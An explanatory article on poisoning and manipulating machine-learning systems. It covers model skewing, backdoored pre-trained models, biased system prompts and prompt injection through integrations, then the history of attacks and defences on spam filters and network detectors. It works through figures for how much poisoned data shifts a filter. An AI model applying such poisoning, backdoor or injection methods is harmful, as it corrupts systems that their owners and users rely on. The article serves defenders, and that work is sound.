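# Model skewing, transfer-learning attacks, deliberate bias and integration abuse in AI systems

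## The four attacks and the parts of an AI system they act on

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Anyone who can change that data, or change the model before it reaches its users, can change what the finished system does. Four attacks exploit this fact or the software around the model. Model skewing shifts what a model learns by feeding false examples or feedback into the data its owner uses to retrain it. A transfer-learning attack tampers with a model that other people use as the starting point for their own, so that their models inherit the fault. Deliberate bias introduction intentionally makes a model treat some group, topic or product differently. Integration abuse uses the links between a model and other software to make the system do something its owner did not intend. The better-known evasion attack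 alters the input at the moment of use without changing the model or its data, for example by marking a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign.

### The life of a model, followed through one bank

A bank might run two AI systems. One is a model that scores loan applications. The other is a chat assistant that answers customers' questions and helps loan officers, using a large language model, which produces text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, calls the first kind of system predictive AI and the second generative AI. It also sorts attackers by capability, meaning the part of the system they control, and these terms help describe who could attack the bank.

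The loan model is trained on the bank's records of past loans. Each record has a set of features, such as income, debts and postcode, and a label for the outcome, repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model in effect draws a line between applicants who look safe and applicants who look risky. An attacker who can add or alter records has training data control, and any deliberate corruption of training data is called data poisoning. Poisoning can introduce bias. For example, if an employee with write access to the loan database relabels repaid loans from one district as defaults, the model learns to refuse people who live there.

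Few banks would train a language model from scratch, so this one builds its assistant on a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained on general data, much of it text from the public web, and which many customers reuse. Vassilev and colleagues observe that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it, more so in generative AI than in predictive AI. A transfer-learning attack exploits this division of labour. The attacker needs control of the model before it reaches the bank, which doesn't require anyone at the bank to mishandle a password. The attacker could be the model's supplier, an intruder in the supplier's systems, or someone who uploads a useful free model and waits for downloads.

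The bank then fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on a much smaller dataset of the bank's own, such as product terms and a few hundred good answers from experienced staff. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights, so earlier behaviour can survive it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern (the trigger), persisted after the downstream user fine-tuned the model. The fine-tuning data is also a target, because whoever writes those few hundred answers can make the assistant recommend one insurance product over its rivals. A supplier could deliver the same bias in a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that customises a large model.

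After deployment, the model's weights stop changing and customers begin using it. An attacker can still introduce bias without any training through the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before every conversation to steer the assistant. Adding one sentence may be enough, and the attacker needs only permission to edit the prompt.

The bank's assistant uses integrations to read the payslips that applicants upload, look up lending policy in a document store, query the loan system and draft emails. Some of these links may follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Integration abuse acts on these links. A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so text in a document can work as a command, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker needs resource control,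 the ability to change something that the assistant will read, and an applicant who uploads a payslip already has it. Controlling the tool at the other end of a link would also work.

After some months, the bank retrains the loan model on the outcomes of recent loans, because borrowers and the economy change. It may also adjust the assistant by preference tuning, which is training on judgements of which answers are better, such as users' upvotes and downvotes. In model skewing, an attacker feeds false data into this retraining. Suppose that 100 past borrowers resembled the attacker and 30 of them defaulted. A model trained on these records estimates the attacker's risk of default at about 30%, and the bank refuses anyone above 25%. Fifty forged records of similar borrowers who repaid lower the default rate in the data to 30 in 150, or 20%. The retrained model now scores the attacker as acceptable,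 even though the default rate among real borrowers has not changed.

The access an attacker needs to skew a model depends on the kind of feedback it learns from. An attacker has to get into the bank's records, or the pipeline that carries them to training, to forge loan outcomes, but needs only a customer account to vote on the assistant's answers. Attackers have targeted systems that keep learning from the public in this way, and Vassilev and colleagues count the campaigns against Gmail's spam filter among the documented cases.

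### Where the names come from

Two of the four names come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a largely volunteer community that publishes free security guidance. Its *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023, draft release 0.3) lists "Transfer Learning Attack" as ML07 and "Model Skewing" as ML08.

OWASP illustrates skewing with a lender much like the bank above. An attacker who wants a loan manipulates the feedback loop and supplies false data showing that high-risk applicants got loans in the past. The lender's system uses this data to update the training set, which raises the attacker's chances of approval. Under OWASP's broader formal definition, skewing occurs when an attacker "manipulates the distribution of the training data". That alone would cover much ordinary data poisoning, which OWASP lists separately as ML02. The countermeasures give a better idea of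 the intended scope of skewing, listed as ML08. Four of the six concern feedback: restricting who can reach the feedback loop, verifying that feedback is authentic, cleaning it before use and looking for anomalies in it.

The other two names, "introducing biases" and "manipulating application integrations", come from the exam for CompTIA's *SecAI+*, a certification for cybersecurity staff that launched on February 17, 2026. The exam gives 40% of its weight to securing AI systems. Under objective 2.6 of CompTIA's *SecAI+ Certification Exam Objectives* (2025), candidates must analyse the evidence of an attack and suggest compensating controls. The list of attacks under that objective includes both names, along with transfer learning attacks and model skewing. All ten of OWASP's headings appear in the list with small changes of wording, and objective 2.1 includes the OWASP list as a resource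 for threat modelling, so CompTIA fairly plainly borrowed from OWASP. CompTIA defines none of the terms in its objectives, and its list of attacks also includes hallucinations and overreliance, though neither needs an attacker.

OWASP's wording of ML07 is confusing. It describes an attacker who "trains a model on one task and then fine-tunes it on another task", which implies that the attacker carries out both steps. Researchers usually use "transfer-learning attack" to mean that an attacker tampers with a pre-trained model and an unsuspecting victim fine-tunes it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a section of its later AI Exchange guide, also explains the term this way. It uses "supply-chain model poisoning" to mean that someone has manipulated a third party's model, and the attack becomes a transfer-learning attack when the recipient trains that model further.

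For ML07, OWASP recommends monitoring and updating the training datasets, using trusted datasets, isolating models from one another, conducting regular security audits, and using differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. None of these specifically checks the supplied model, so a bank could keep its own datasets clean and still fine-tune a model that already contained a backdoor. Researchers have also studied the reverse case, more clearly called data poisoning, in which the pre-trained model is clean and the attacker corrupts the small dataset that the victim uses for fine-tuning.

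### Labels of different kinds

The four labels overlap because they are based on different things. Model skewing and transfer-learning attacks are named for how corruption enters a model. Deliberate bias is named for the result, however the corruption entered. Integration abuse is named for where it happens, at the connection between the model and other software.

One incident can therefore carry two labels. If the fifty forged records all concern borrowers from one district, the attacker has both skewed and biased the model. A supplier that trains a model to favour its own products, and lets others build on that model, has combined a transfer-learning attack with deliberate bias. A hostile document could also lead the assistant to write false outcomes into the loan system, abusing an integration to skew the next version of the loan model. Anyone who counts incidents by label will count some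 of them twice. The bank may discover a bias by comparing approval rates across districts, but it will not learn from this how the bias got in. Unless the bank closes that route, the bias may return at the next retraining.

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable or useless, to make it produce outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), to extract private information and, for generative AI, to get around restrictions on misuse. Their index has no class named skewing, transfer learning or bias, but the nearest matches are listed below.

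| Attack | Nearest class in NIST AI 100-2 | When the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model skewing | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) or targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | The first if the model gets worse in general, the second if it fails on chosen cases |
| Transfer-learning attack | Supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | When the victim builds on the supplied model; backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) also applies if there is a trigger |
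| Deliberate bias introduction | Subpopulation poisoning, under targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | Only when the bias enters through training data |
| Integration abuse | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) or compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | The first for hostile text in outside material, the second for harm to the linked systems |

Deliberate bias fits the index worst. Subpopulation poisoning corrupts a model's predictions for everyone who shares certain features, which fairly describes the relabelled district, but it doesn't cover a slanted system prompt, which involves no training data. Some details of the index that Vassilev and colleagues compiled may also change, because NIST posted a notice in June 2025 of an error on one of its pages.

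### What a compensating control is

In the strict sense, a compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation uses when it cannot apply the required one, and that offers comparable protection. NIST uses the term this way in its catalogue of security controls, as does PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's data security standard. OWASP follows this usage when it advises teams that cannot immediately patch a vulnerable component to restrict the affected tools, isolate them more tightly, increase monitoring or temporarily switch the function off.

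CompTIA uses the term more loosely, for more or less any safeguard that a candidate might suggest after seeing evidence of an attack. Its list has eight:

- prompt firewalls, which screen the text going to or from a model
- model guardrails, which limit what a model may take in or produce
- access controls
- data integrity controls, which detect or prevent tampering with data
- encryption
- prompt templates, which put a user's words into a fixed, prewritten prompt
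- rate limiting, which caps the number of requests in a given time
- least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions that its task requires

A bank should have most of these controls in any case. Access control on the loan database, for example, is an ordinary safeguard rather than a compensating one. CompTIA does not pair the controls with particular attacks, but some pairings are easy to make. Data integrity controls and rate limits make it harder to flood a feedback loop with forgeries, and least privilege reduces the damage that a manipulated assistant can do through its integrations. The controls help much less against a tampered pre-trained model. Encryption protects a model regardless of whether it is sound, and an integrity check can show that a file has not changed since its release, but not that the model was sound when the supplier released it.

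The strict meaning is most useful in that last case. The bank would like to inspect the model for backdoors, but OWASP points out that a model contains no code to review and that its parameters make no sense to a human reader. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness against supply-chain model poisoning a critical open problem. One measure they describe is to treat the model as untrusted and design the application so that outputs under an attacker's control can do less harm. At the bank, the assistant could be allowed to draft a loan approval letter that only a loan officer can send.

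## Skewing filters that learn from their users, 2004 to 2018

In the early 2000s, email users began to adopt spam filters that learned from their own mail. These filters counted how often each word appeared in spam and in good mail, and updated the counts when the user corrected a mistake. Paul Graham, an early advocate of the method, argued in December 2002 that spammers could not beat it by padding their messages with innocent words. The most innocent words in anyone's mail are words like friends' names and terms from work, which differ for every recipient and which a spammer has no way to find out. If some trick did work for a while, users would report the messages and the filters would learn to catch them.

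Much of the early testing supported this view. Graham-Cumming (2006), of the POPFile spam filter project, reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*. In his own 2004 test, he added random words to a spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that well-chosen words worked much better, but that retraining the filter stopped all their attacks, even when the retraining data had been poisoned. Graham-Cumming concluded that regular retraining was vital.

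One study in his review suggested the opposite. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In two tests, the filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. The filter had correctly learned that these words occurred in spam, and it began marking good mail that contained them as spam. Retraining on padded spam may therefore stop the padding from working, but also cause the filter to reject more ordinary mail.

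Graham-Cumming also found a way to weaken a filter that retrained on its own classifications. Such filters often estimate how typical a word is of spam by calculating the percentage of spam messages that contain it. If a word appears in 50 of 100 spam messages, adding 900 spam messages that each contain only a made-up word lowers its percentage from 50% to 5%. The percentages for all other spam words fall too. In his test, the share of spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. But it took 341,700 extra messages to get about a hundred through, and Graham-Cumming judged the attack real but impractical.

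### How honest reports broke SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described a far easier attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. They also assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and that the organisation always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything or file a false report, because the harm comes from the words in the spam itself.

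SpamBayes begins by giving each word a score, using formulas that Barreno (2008) sets out in his thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *g* is the share of good messages that contain it, the raw score is

*P* = *s* / (*s* + *g*)

A word scores 1 if it appears only in spam and 0 if it appears only in good mail. Because a few appearances are weak evidence, SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value *b*. For a word with initial score *P* that appears in *n* training messages, the final score is (*kb* + *nP*) / (*k* + *n*), where *k* sets the strength of the adjustment.

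To judge a new message, the filter uses up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It treats each word as independent evidence and uses a standard statistical test to combine the word scores into one message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages that score 0.15 or less as good, those that score above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

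Suppose the training set holds 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "meeting" appears in 500 good messages and 25 spam messages, and "gasket" appears in 20 good messages and one spam message, so both have a raw score of about 0.05. The attacker then sends 100 messages that contain both words, and the organisation trains the filter on them as spam. The score for "meeting" rises only to 0.20, because the word appears in so many good messages, but the score for "gasket" rises to 0.83. Most words are rare, like "gasket", so a small number of messages can turn much of a person's vocabulary into evidence of spam.

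Nelson and colleagues tested two forms of the attack. The indiscriminate form, which they call a dictionary attack, aims to make the filter block so much good mail that the victim turns it off and sees all the spam again. Each attack message contains a long list of words. Because the list includes nearly every word, the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter to a particular person, something Graham had argued spammers can't know. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another held the 90,000 most common words in Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

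The Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of good mail when the attacker controlled 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) repeated the attack for *The security of machine learning*, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages, and it did more damage. The table gives their results for good mail, again with the attacker controlling 1% of the training set. Its last row is a theoretical limit, in which the attack messages contain every possible word.

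| Words in the attack messages | Good mail labelled good | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The attacked filters also caught more spam than before, 98% or more compared with 80%, so an owner who checked only how much spam the filter stopped would have seen an improvement. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An owner who checked message length would almost certainly notice the attack emails, although the attacker could try to adapt.

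The focused form of the attack is much smaller and aims to block one particular email. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid might send the client spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. When the client's filter trains on this spam, the scores of those words rise. The scores of other words fall slightly because the total number of spam messages has grown, an effect that Graham-Cumming used on a far larger scale. The rise outweighs the fall, so the attacker can succeed after guessing only some of the bid's words.

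In the 2010 tests, the attacker again controlled 1% of the training messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email got it mislabelled in 70% of cases, though nearly always as unsure. With half the words, the rate was 94%. With 90% of the words, the filter never labelled the email good, and it labelled it spam in 79% of cases. These rates are uncertain because the sources conflict. For an inbox of 5,000 messages, 100 attack emails and an attacker who knows half the words, Nelson and colleagues report that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time, while Barreno's thesis from the same year reports nearly 100%. In all three works, the attack gets stronger as the attacker guesses more words.

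In 2010, Barreno and colleagues wrote of machine learning's ability to adapt, "That adaptability is also a vulnerability." They tested defences too, which are part of the history of data validation.

### How false reports move a threshold

Nelson and colleagues deliberately limited their attacker to messages that the filter's owner labels as spam. They noted that an attacker who could get messages labelled as good might do more harm by getting spam into the inbox. Email services that let users mark messages as "not spam" give attackers a way to get those labels.

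A simplified filter might score each message and block anything above a threshold set midway between the mean score of good mail and the mean score of spam. If those means are 2 and 8, the threshold is 5. The training data contain 900 good messages. An attacker with many accounts then reports 100 typical spam messages as "not spam", and the filter counts them as good at the next retraining. The mean score of mail labelled good rises to (900 × 2 + 100 × 8) / 1,000 = 2.6, and the threshold rises to (2.6 + 8) / 2 = 5.3. With 300 false reports, the mean would rise to 3.5 and the threshold to 5.75, so a spam message that scores 5.5 would reach the inbox.

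In general, if a share *p* of the supposedly good mail is really spam, the threshold is 5 + 3*p*. Because the threshold depends on this share rather than on the number of false reports, an attacker would need 30,000 false reports to move it to 5.75 at a service with 90,000 good messages in its training data. With 900 good messages, 450 false reports raise the threshold to 6, but no number of them would let the average spam message through, because the threshold always stays below 8. Skewing this filter therefore mainly helps spam that already looks fairly innocent.

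### Poisoning in small steps

Because a sudden jump in a threshold might attract attention, an attacker can move it in small steps, so that each retraining makes the next step look normal. Suppose the filter above accepts no reports and retrains every week on its own verdicts. Each week it receives 900 legitimate messages and 300 from an attacker, who writes them to score just under the threshold. The filter accepts all 1,200 as good. After one retraining the threshold is 5.38, so the attacker can make the next week's messages slightly more like spam, and the threshold moves to 5.42. At 300 messages a week it settles at about 5.43. If the attacker worked up to 900 a week, it would climb to 6, even though the filter would have classified every one of the attacker's messages as good.

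*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied slow poisoning of a detector that watches an internet provider's network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of measurements. Four patterns were enough to describe most of the traffic on Abilene, a US research network. The detector treats those patterns as normal, removes them from each new measurement, and raises an alarm if what remains is large enough.

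An attacker who plans to flood a target can prepare by adding bursts of junk traffic, known as chaff, to the same route through the network. PCA captures variation, so enough chaff tilts one of the detector's patterns towards that route. When the flood comes, the detector treats much of it as normal variation, and too little remains to set off the alarm. The chaff works best if the attacker adds more of it when traffic on the route is already heavy, which requires some knowledge of the traffic. The attacker also needs a foothold where the route enters the network, such as a compromised router.

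Rubinstein and colleagues assume that the provider retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything the detector flagged. This exclusion should protect the detector from a large burst of chaff, but a small burst goes unflagged and stays in the training data. The retrained detector tolerates slightly more variation on that route, so the attacker can add more chaff the next week. The group calls this the Boiling Frog method, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heating water.

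*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, a short abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), reports that the detector missed 4% of floods on clean data from Abilene. When the attacker added chaff for one week, raising average traffic on the links along the route by 10%, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker increased the volume by only 5% from week to week for three weeks, it missed 50%. A companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), likewise found that the slow method needs much less chaff and takes only moderately longer. To use it, the attacker would have to know roughly when the provider retrains the detector.

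Researchers have since applied the idea to other detectors. *BEBP* (2018) describes an attack on systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. The attacker repeatedly adds examples that the current model accepts as normal but that lie close to its boundary, and each retraining moves the boundary further into the region of real intrusions. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) considers a detector that monitors physical readings, such as the water level in a tank, and retrains only on data that raised no alert. Poisoning is harder under this rule because the poisoned data must also escape detection, but an attacker can still shift the model gradually. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), however, Kravchik and Shabtai judged neural-network detectors in industrial control more robust to poisoning than models in other fields.

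### The campaigns against Gmail

The attacks described so far were experiments. The best-known account of skewing in real use is *Attacks against machine learning* by Bursztein (2018), who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse. He writes that advanced spam groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He also calls model skewing the most common kind of data poisoning Google observes.

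These campaigns used false labels to get spam through the filter, as in the threshold example, whereas the SpamBayes attack used true labels to make the filter block good mail. Bursztein doesn't give the number of false reports, name the groups or say whether any attempt changed what Gmail let through. His account is good evidence that spammers thought skewing was worth trying, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so skewing one part would not necessarily change the final verdict.

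*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an undated article on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, gives some idea of how much false data an attacker might need. It describes the company's test attack on a model that quarantines suspicious emails. The imagined attacker sends spam with headers that imitate a rival company's, so that the model will quarantine all the rival's mail. Once this spam exceeded 5% of the training data, the model became strongly inclined to quarantine the rival's real mail. Its precision and its recall, the share of spam it caught, barely changed, so an engineer relying on those two measures would have released it.

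But Securelist calculates that with more than 100 million emails in the training data, an attacker would have to send over 5 million to reach 5%, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice. In the SpamBayes test, 1% of the 10,000 messages is only about 100 emails. A filter that a small organisation trains itself may therefore be easier to skew than a global email service's, even though the global service attracts more attackers. Securelist also added a backdoor triggered by a date in the header, which needed only 0.1% of the data.

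### When feedback becomes a weapon

Bursztein separates skewing, which helps the attackers' own content, from what he calls feedback weaponization. In the second kind of attack, attackers use ratings, reports or similar tools to make a system treat someone else's legitimate content as abusive. His main example is from 2017, when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking. He also shows a post from a black-market forum about using Google to take out a competitor. Other attackers want revenge, and some give fake likes to innocent people's content so that the attackers' own content looks less unusual.

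The distinction is useful, but it mostly concerns who is harmed. The focused attack on SpamBayes and Kaspersky's test both target a rival's mail, which sounds like weaponization, yet both work by corrupting what a model learns. A flood of one-star ratings may not involve learning. If a store simply averages the stars, the ratings do damage without any retraining, and the store can undo it by deleting them. Bursztein classes both kinds of abuse as data poisoning, which is too broad a use of the term when no model learns from the ratings.

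Fake ratings skew recommender systems that learn people's tastes from the ratings of similar people. The attacker creates many false accounts and has each of them rate popular films or products much as ordinary customers would, so that the system finds them similar to real people. Each account then gives the attacker's product the highest rating, or a competitor's product the lowest. The system uses these ratings to predict what the real customers whom the accounts resemble will like. Researchers have studied such "shilling attacks" since the early 2000s.

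### What is known about Tay

Writers on AI security often cite the chatbot Tay as a model that its users poisoned. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline. Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability, but it didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

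Reporters at the time found that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote. Some of its worst posts were copies of this kind, which a chatbot can produce without learning anything from its users. Tay composed others itself, and Microsoft has not published enough about the system to show where those came from. Further training on users' messages may have changed the model, which would make this a case of skewing. Tay may also have stored earlier conversations and reused phrases from them, or its original training data may already have contained similar language. Experiments on whether users' feedback can corrupt a language model came years later.

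## Validating data before a model is retrained, 2008 to 2019

The attacks on spam filters and traffic detectors worked because the owners retrained their models on whatever data had arrived. Data validation checks new data before it can affect users. The owner can examine each batch, limit how much of it comes from one source, or train a trial model on it and see what changes.

### Schemas and distribution checks

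A schema is a written description of what the data should look like. For a spam filter, it might require every training record to have a date, a sender, a text and a label of either "spam" or "good". Software compares each new batch with the schema and lists whatever doesn't fit, such as a missing date or an unknown label. An engineer then corrects the data, or updates the schema if the change was legitimate.

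*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of product teams at Google used to check several petabytes of data a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Google needed it partly because training software tends to keep running when its data is faulty. If a bug fills a column with zeros, nothing crashes, and the team may only notice when the model's predictions get worse. The paper reports that the system helped teams detect errors earlier, build better models and spend less time debugging.

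Schema checks help against accidental errors, but an attacker's data usually has the right format, and a false "not spam" report fits the schema as well as an honest one. A distribution check is more likely to catch false reports because it covers the batch as a whole. TensorFlow (2018), Google's open-source machine-learning project, offers a free tool that compares the statistics of successive versions of the training data and reports any drift beyond the limits set in the schema.

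The simplified filter from the previous section has 900 good messages in its training data. Suppose 18 of these, or 2%, are there because users reported them as "not spam". An attacker's 300 false reports raise that share to 318 in 1,200, or 26.5%. If the owner allows the share to change by up to five percentage points between versions, the check flags the jump. But an attacker who stays just under the limit can reach the same share in five retrainings, because after the first retraining, each comparison is with a version the attacker has already poisoned.

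Comparing every batch with one old, trusted version would expose the climb. But ordinary mail changes too, so false alarms would increase over time, and engineers start to ignore a system that raises too many. False alarms were a practical problem even without attackers. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for a large technology company, mainly to improve precision, meaning the share of alarms that point to a real fault. In their case study, precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

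### Capping what one account can contribute

Bursztein advises owners to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, for example by capping the number of examples each user can contribute. If the 300 false reports come from ten accounts and the owner counts only three from each, 30 reports enter the training data. Spam then makes up 30 of the 930 supposedly good messages, and the threshold moves to about 5.1 instead of 5.75.

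Bursztein's alternative is to give each further report from the same user less weight. If the first report counts fully and each later one counts half as much as the one before, no account can count for more than two reports. The ten accounts would then move the threshold to about 5.07 at most, however many reports they filed.

Both methods fail against an attacker with enough accounts. With a cap of three, 100 accounts can file 300 reports that all count, and the threshold moves to 5.75 as if there were no cap. Lowering the cap to one would mean the attacker needed 300 accounts, but it would also discard most of the reports from honest people who report often. Accounts are not hard to get. Bursztein describes busy black-market forums that sell accounts and internet addresses. He blames the forums' growth on the limits that services place on repeated testing of their filters, but a buyer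 could just as easily use the accounts to file false reports. A cap therefore stops a lone attacker with a few accounts but only makes the attack more expensive for an organised group.

A cap on messages would be even less effective against the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. That attack needed only about 100 emails, each filled with ordinary words, and an attacker could send each one from a different address.

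### Reject on negative impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a method called "reject on negative impact", which tests how each new message affects the filter. The owner trains one filter on a small sample of existing mail and a second on the same sample plus the new message. Both filters then classify a quiz set of other messages whose correct labels the owner knows. If the second filter makes clearly more mistakes, the owner leaves the new message out of the training data. Repeating the test with several samples makes one unusual sample less likely to decide the result.

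The first trial, in 2008, was small, with samples of 20 messages and quiz sets of 50. It tested seven versions of the dictionary attack and 120 ordinary spam messages. Every attack email reduced the number of good messages the filter labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught all the attack emails without rejecting any ordinary spam.

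Barreno and colleagues repeated the test in 2010 with inboxes of about 1,000 messages. To set a threshold for rejection, they first measured how 50 ordinary messages affected the filter's accuracy. They then rejected any new message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median of those 50. The method again rejected every dictionary email, and the filter then worked as well as it did when the method ran on mail without an attack.

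The method also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, and the share of good mail that the filter labelled correctly fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes a filter less accurate. Training took about 100 times as long, although Barreno and colleagues had not tried to optimize the code. They warn that the method could reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from.

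The method did much worse against the focused attack, which aims to block one particular email. It rejected only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the words in the target email, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The table shows the share of target emails that the filter still labelled good.

| Words guessed | Labelled good, no defence | Labelled good, with "reject on negative impact" |
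|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 21% |

The difference comes from the quiz set. A dictionary email raises the scores of so many words that it makes the filter less accurate on almost any group of messages, including the quiz set. A focused attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, and the quiz set may contain nothing like it. An owner who expected an attack on a supplier's bid could add similar bids to the quiz set, but would have to guess the target in advance.

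Testing messages one at a time also misses attacks in which each message has very little effect. In the threshold example, a single false "not spam" report moves the threshold from 5 to about 5.003. The test detects this change only if a message in the quiz set scores between those two numbers. All 300 reports could therefore pass individually but together move the threshold to 5.75. Each message has more effect in the small samples that the researchers used, but even with only 50 good messages, one false report moves the threshold to just 5.06.

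The owner could instead test the 300 reports as a batch, which takes much less computation. This would reveal the shift as long as the quiz set contained some spam scoring between 5 and 5.75. But rejecting a batch discards the honest reports in it, so an attacker who adds some false reports to every batch could stop the filter from learning anything new.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack emails in the training data and moving the filter's cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and good mail, so different cut-offs might still separate them. They trained the filter on half the data, scored the other half and chose new cut-offs from those scores. The filter then never labelled good mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

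### Checking the retrained model

An owner can also retrain on all the data and check the new model before deploying it. Bursztein recommends comparing it with its predecessor on the same traffic. In a "dark launch", both models classify live mail but only the old model's verdicts take effect. The owner could also let the new model classify mail for a small share of users, or run both models on stored mail.

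Suppose this week's mail includes 40 messages that score between 5 and 5.75. The old filter blocks all of them, the poisoned filter accepts them, and the two filters' verdicts on all other mail are the same. An engineer who reads those 40 messages will probably find that most are spam. The engineer would learn less from the number of changed verdicts alone, because a useful update also changes some.

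The comparison is weaker against slow poisoning. If the attacker moves the threshold by 0.05 at each retraining, each new filter differs from the last on only a few messages. The owner could also compare the new filter with a much older one, but would then have to separate the attacker's changes from all the legitimate changes made since.

Bursztein's other check is a reference set of selected attacks and normal content, which he calls a golden dataset. A new model must classify the set correctly before it can go into use. The set stays the same when the model changes, so if it includes a spam message that scores 5.5, any filter with a threshold above 5.5 fails, whether the threshold rose in one step or in twenty.

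Like a quiz set, a reference set can only catch failures on the kinds of examples someone thought to include. It would have exposed Kaspersky's test attack on a rival company's mail only if it had contained some of that mail. The owner must also keep the set up to date without letting attackers influence what goes into it. Bursztein recommends these checks based on experience at Google but doesn't report how many poisoned models they stopped.

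### Attacks built to pass outlier filters

Another common defence removes outliers, the training examples that look least like the others with the same label. The owner of the simplified filter might discard any message reported as good that scores above 6. This removes the attacker's typical spam, which scores 8. If the attacker instead reports 300 spam messages that score 5.9 as good, they all stay in the training data. The mean score of the good mail rises from 2 to 2.98, and the threshold from 5 to 5.49. The outlier filter reduces the damage by about a third, but it also discards every honest report about the spam filter's worst mistakes, the good messages that scored above 6.

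In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five outlier filters on models with thousands of features. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of the examples with each label. Two measured how far an example lay from the average example with its label. The other three looked for examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples that a trial model fitted badly, and examples that didn't follow the main patterns in the data.

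Attackers got past filters based on neighbours, fit or patterns by placing poisoned examples close together. An example with several near-copies beside it no longer looks isolated, and a trial model is more likely to fit a whole group than a single point. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the simple two-class models they studied, an attack can be just as effective with only two distinct points, one for each label. An attacker can avoid the removal of exact duplicates by adding a little random variation to each copy.

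Copies don't help against the filters based on averages, because a few examples can't move an average very far. Against these filters, the attackers calculated which examples would do the most harm while staying within the permitted distance.

The poisoned examples were equal in number to 3% of the clean training data. On emails from the energy company Enron, about 124 poisoned messages raised the spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. An attack counted as successful only if it did serious damage against each of the five outlier filters. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade such filters, failed this test.

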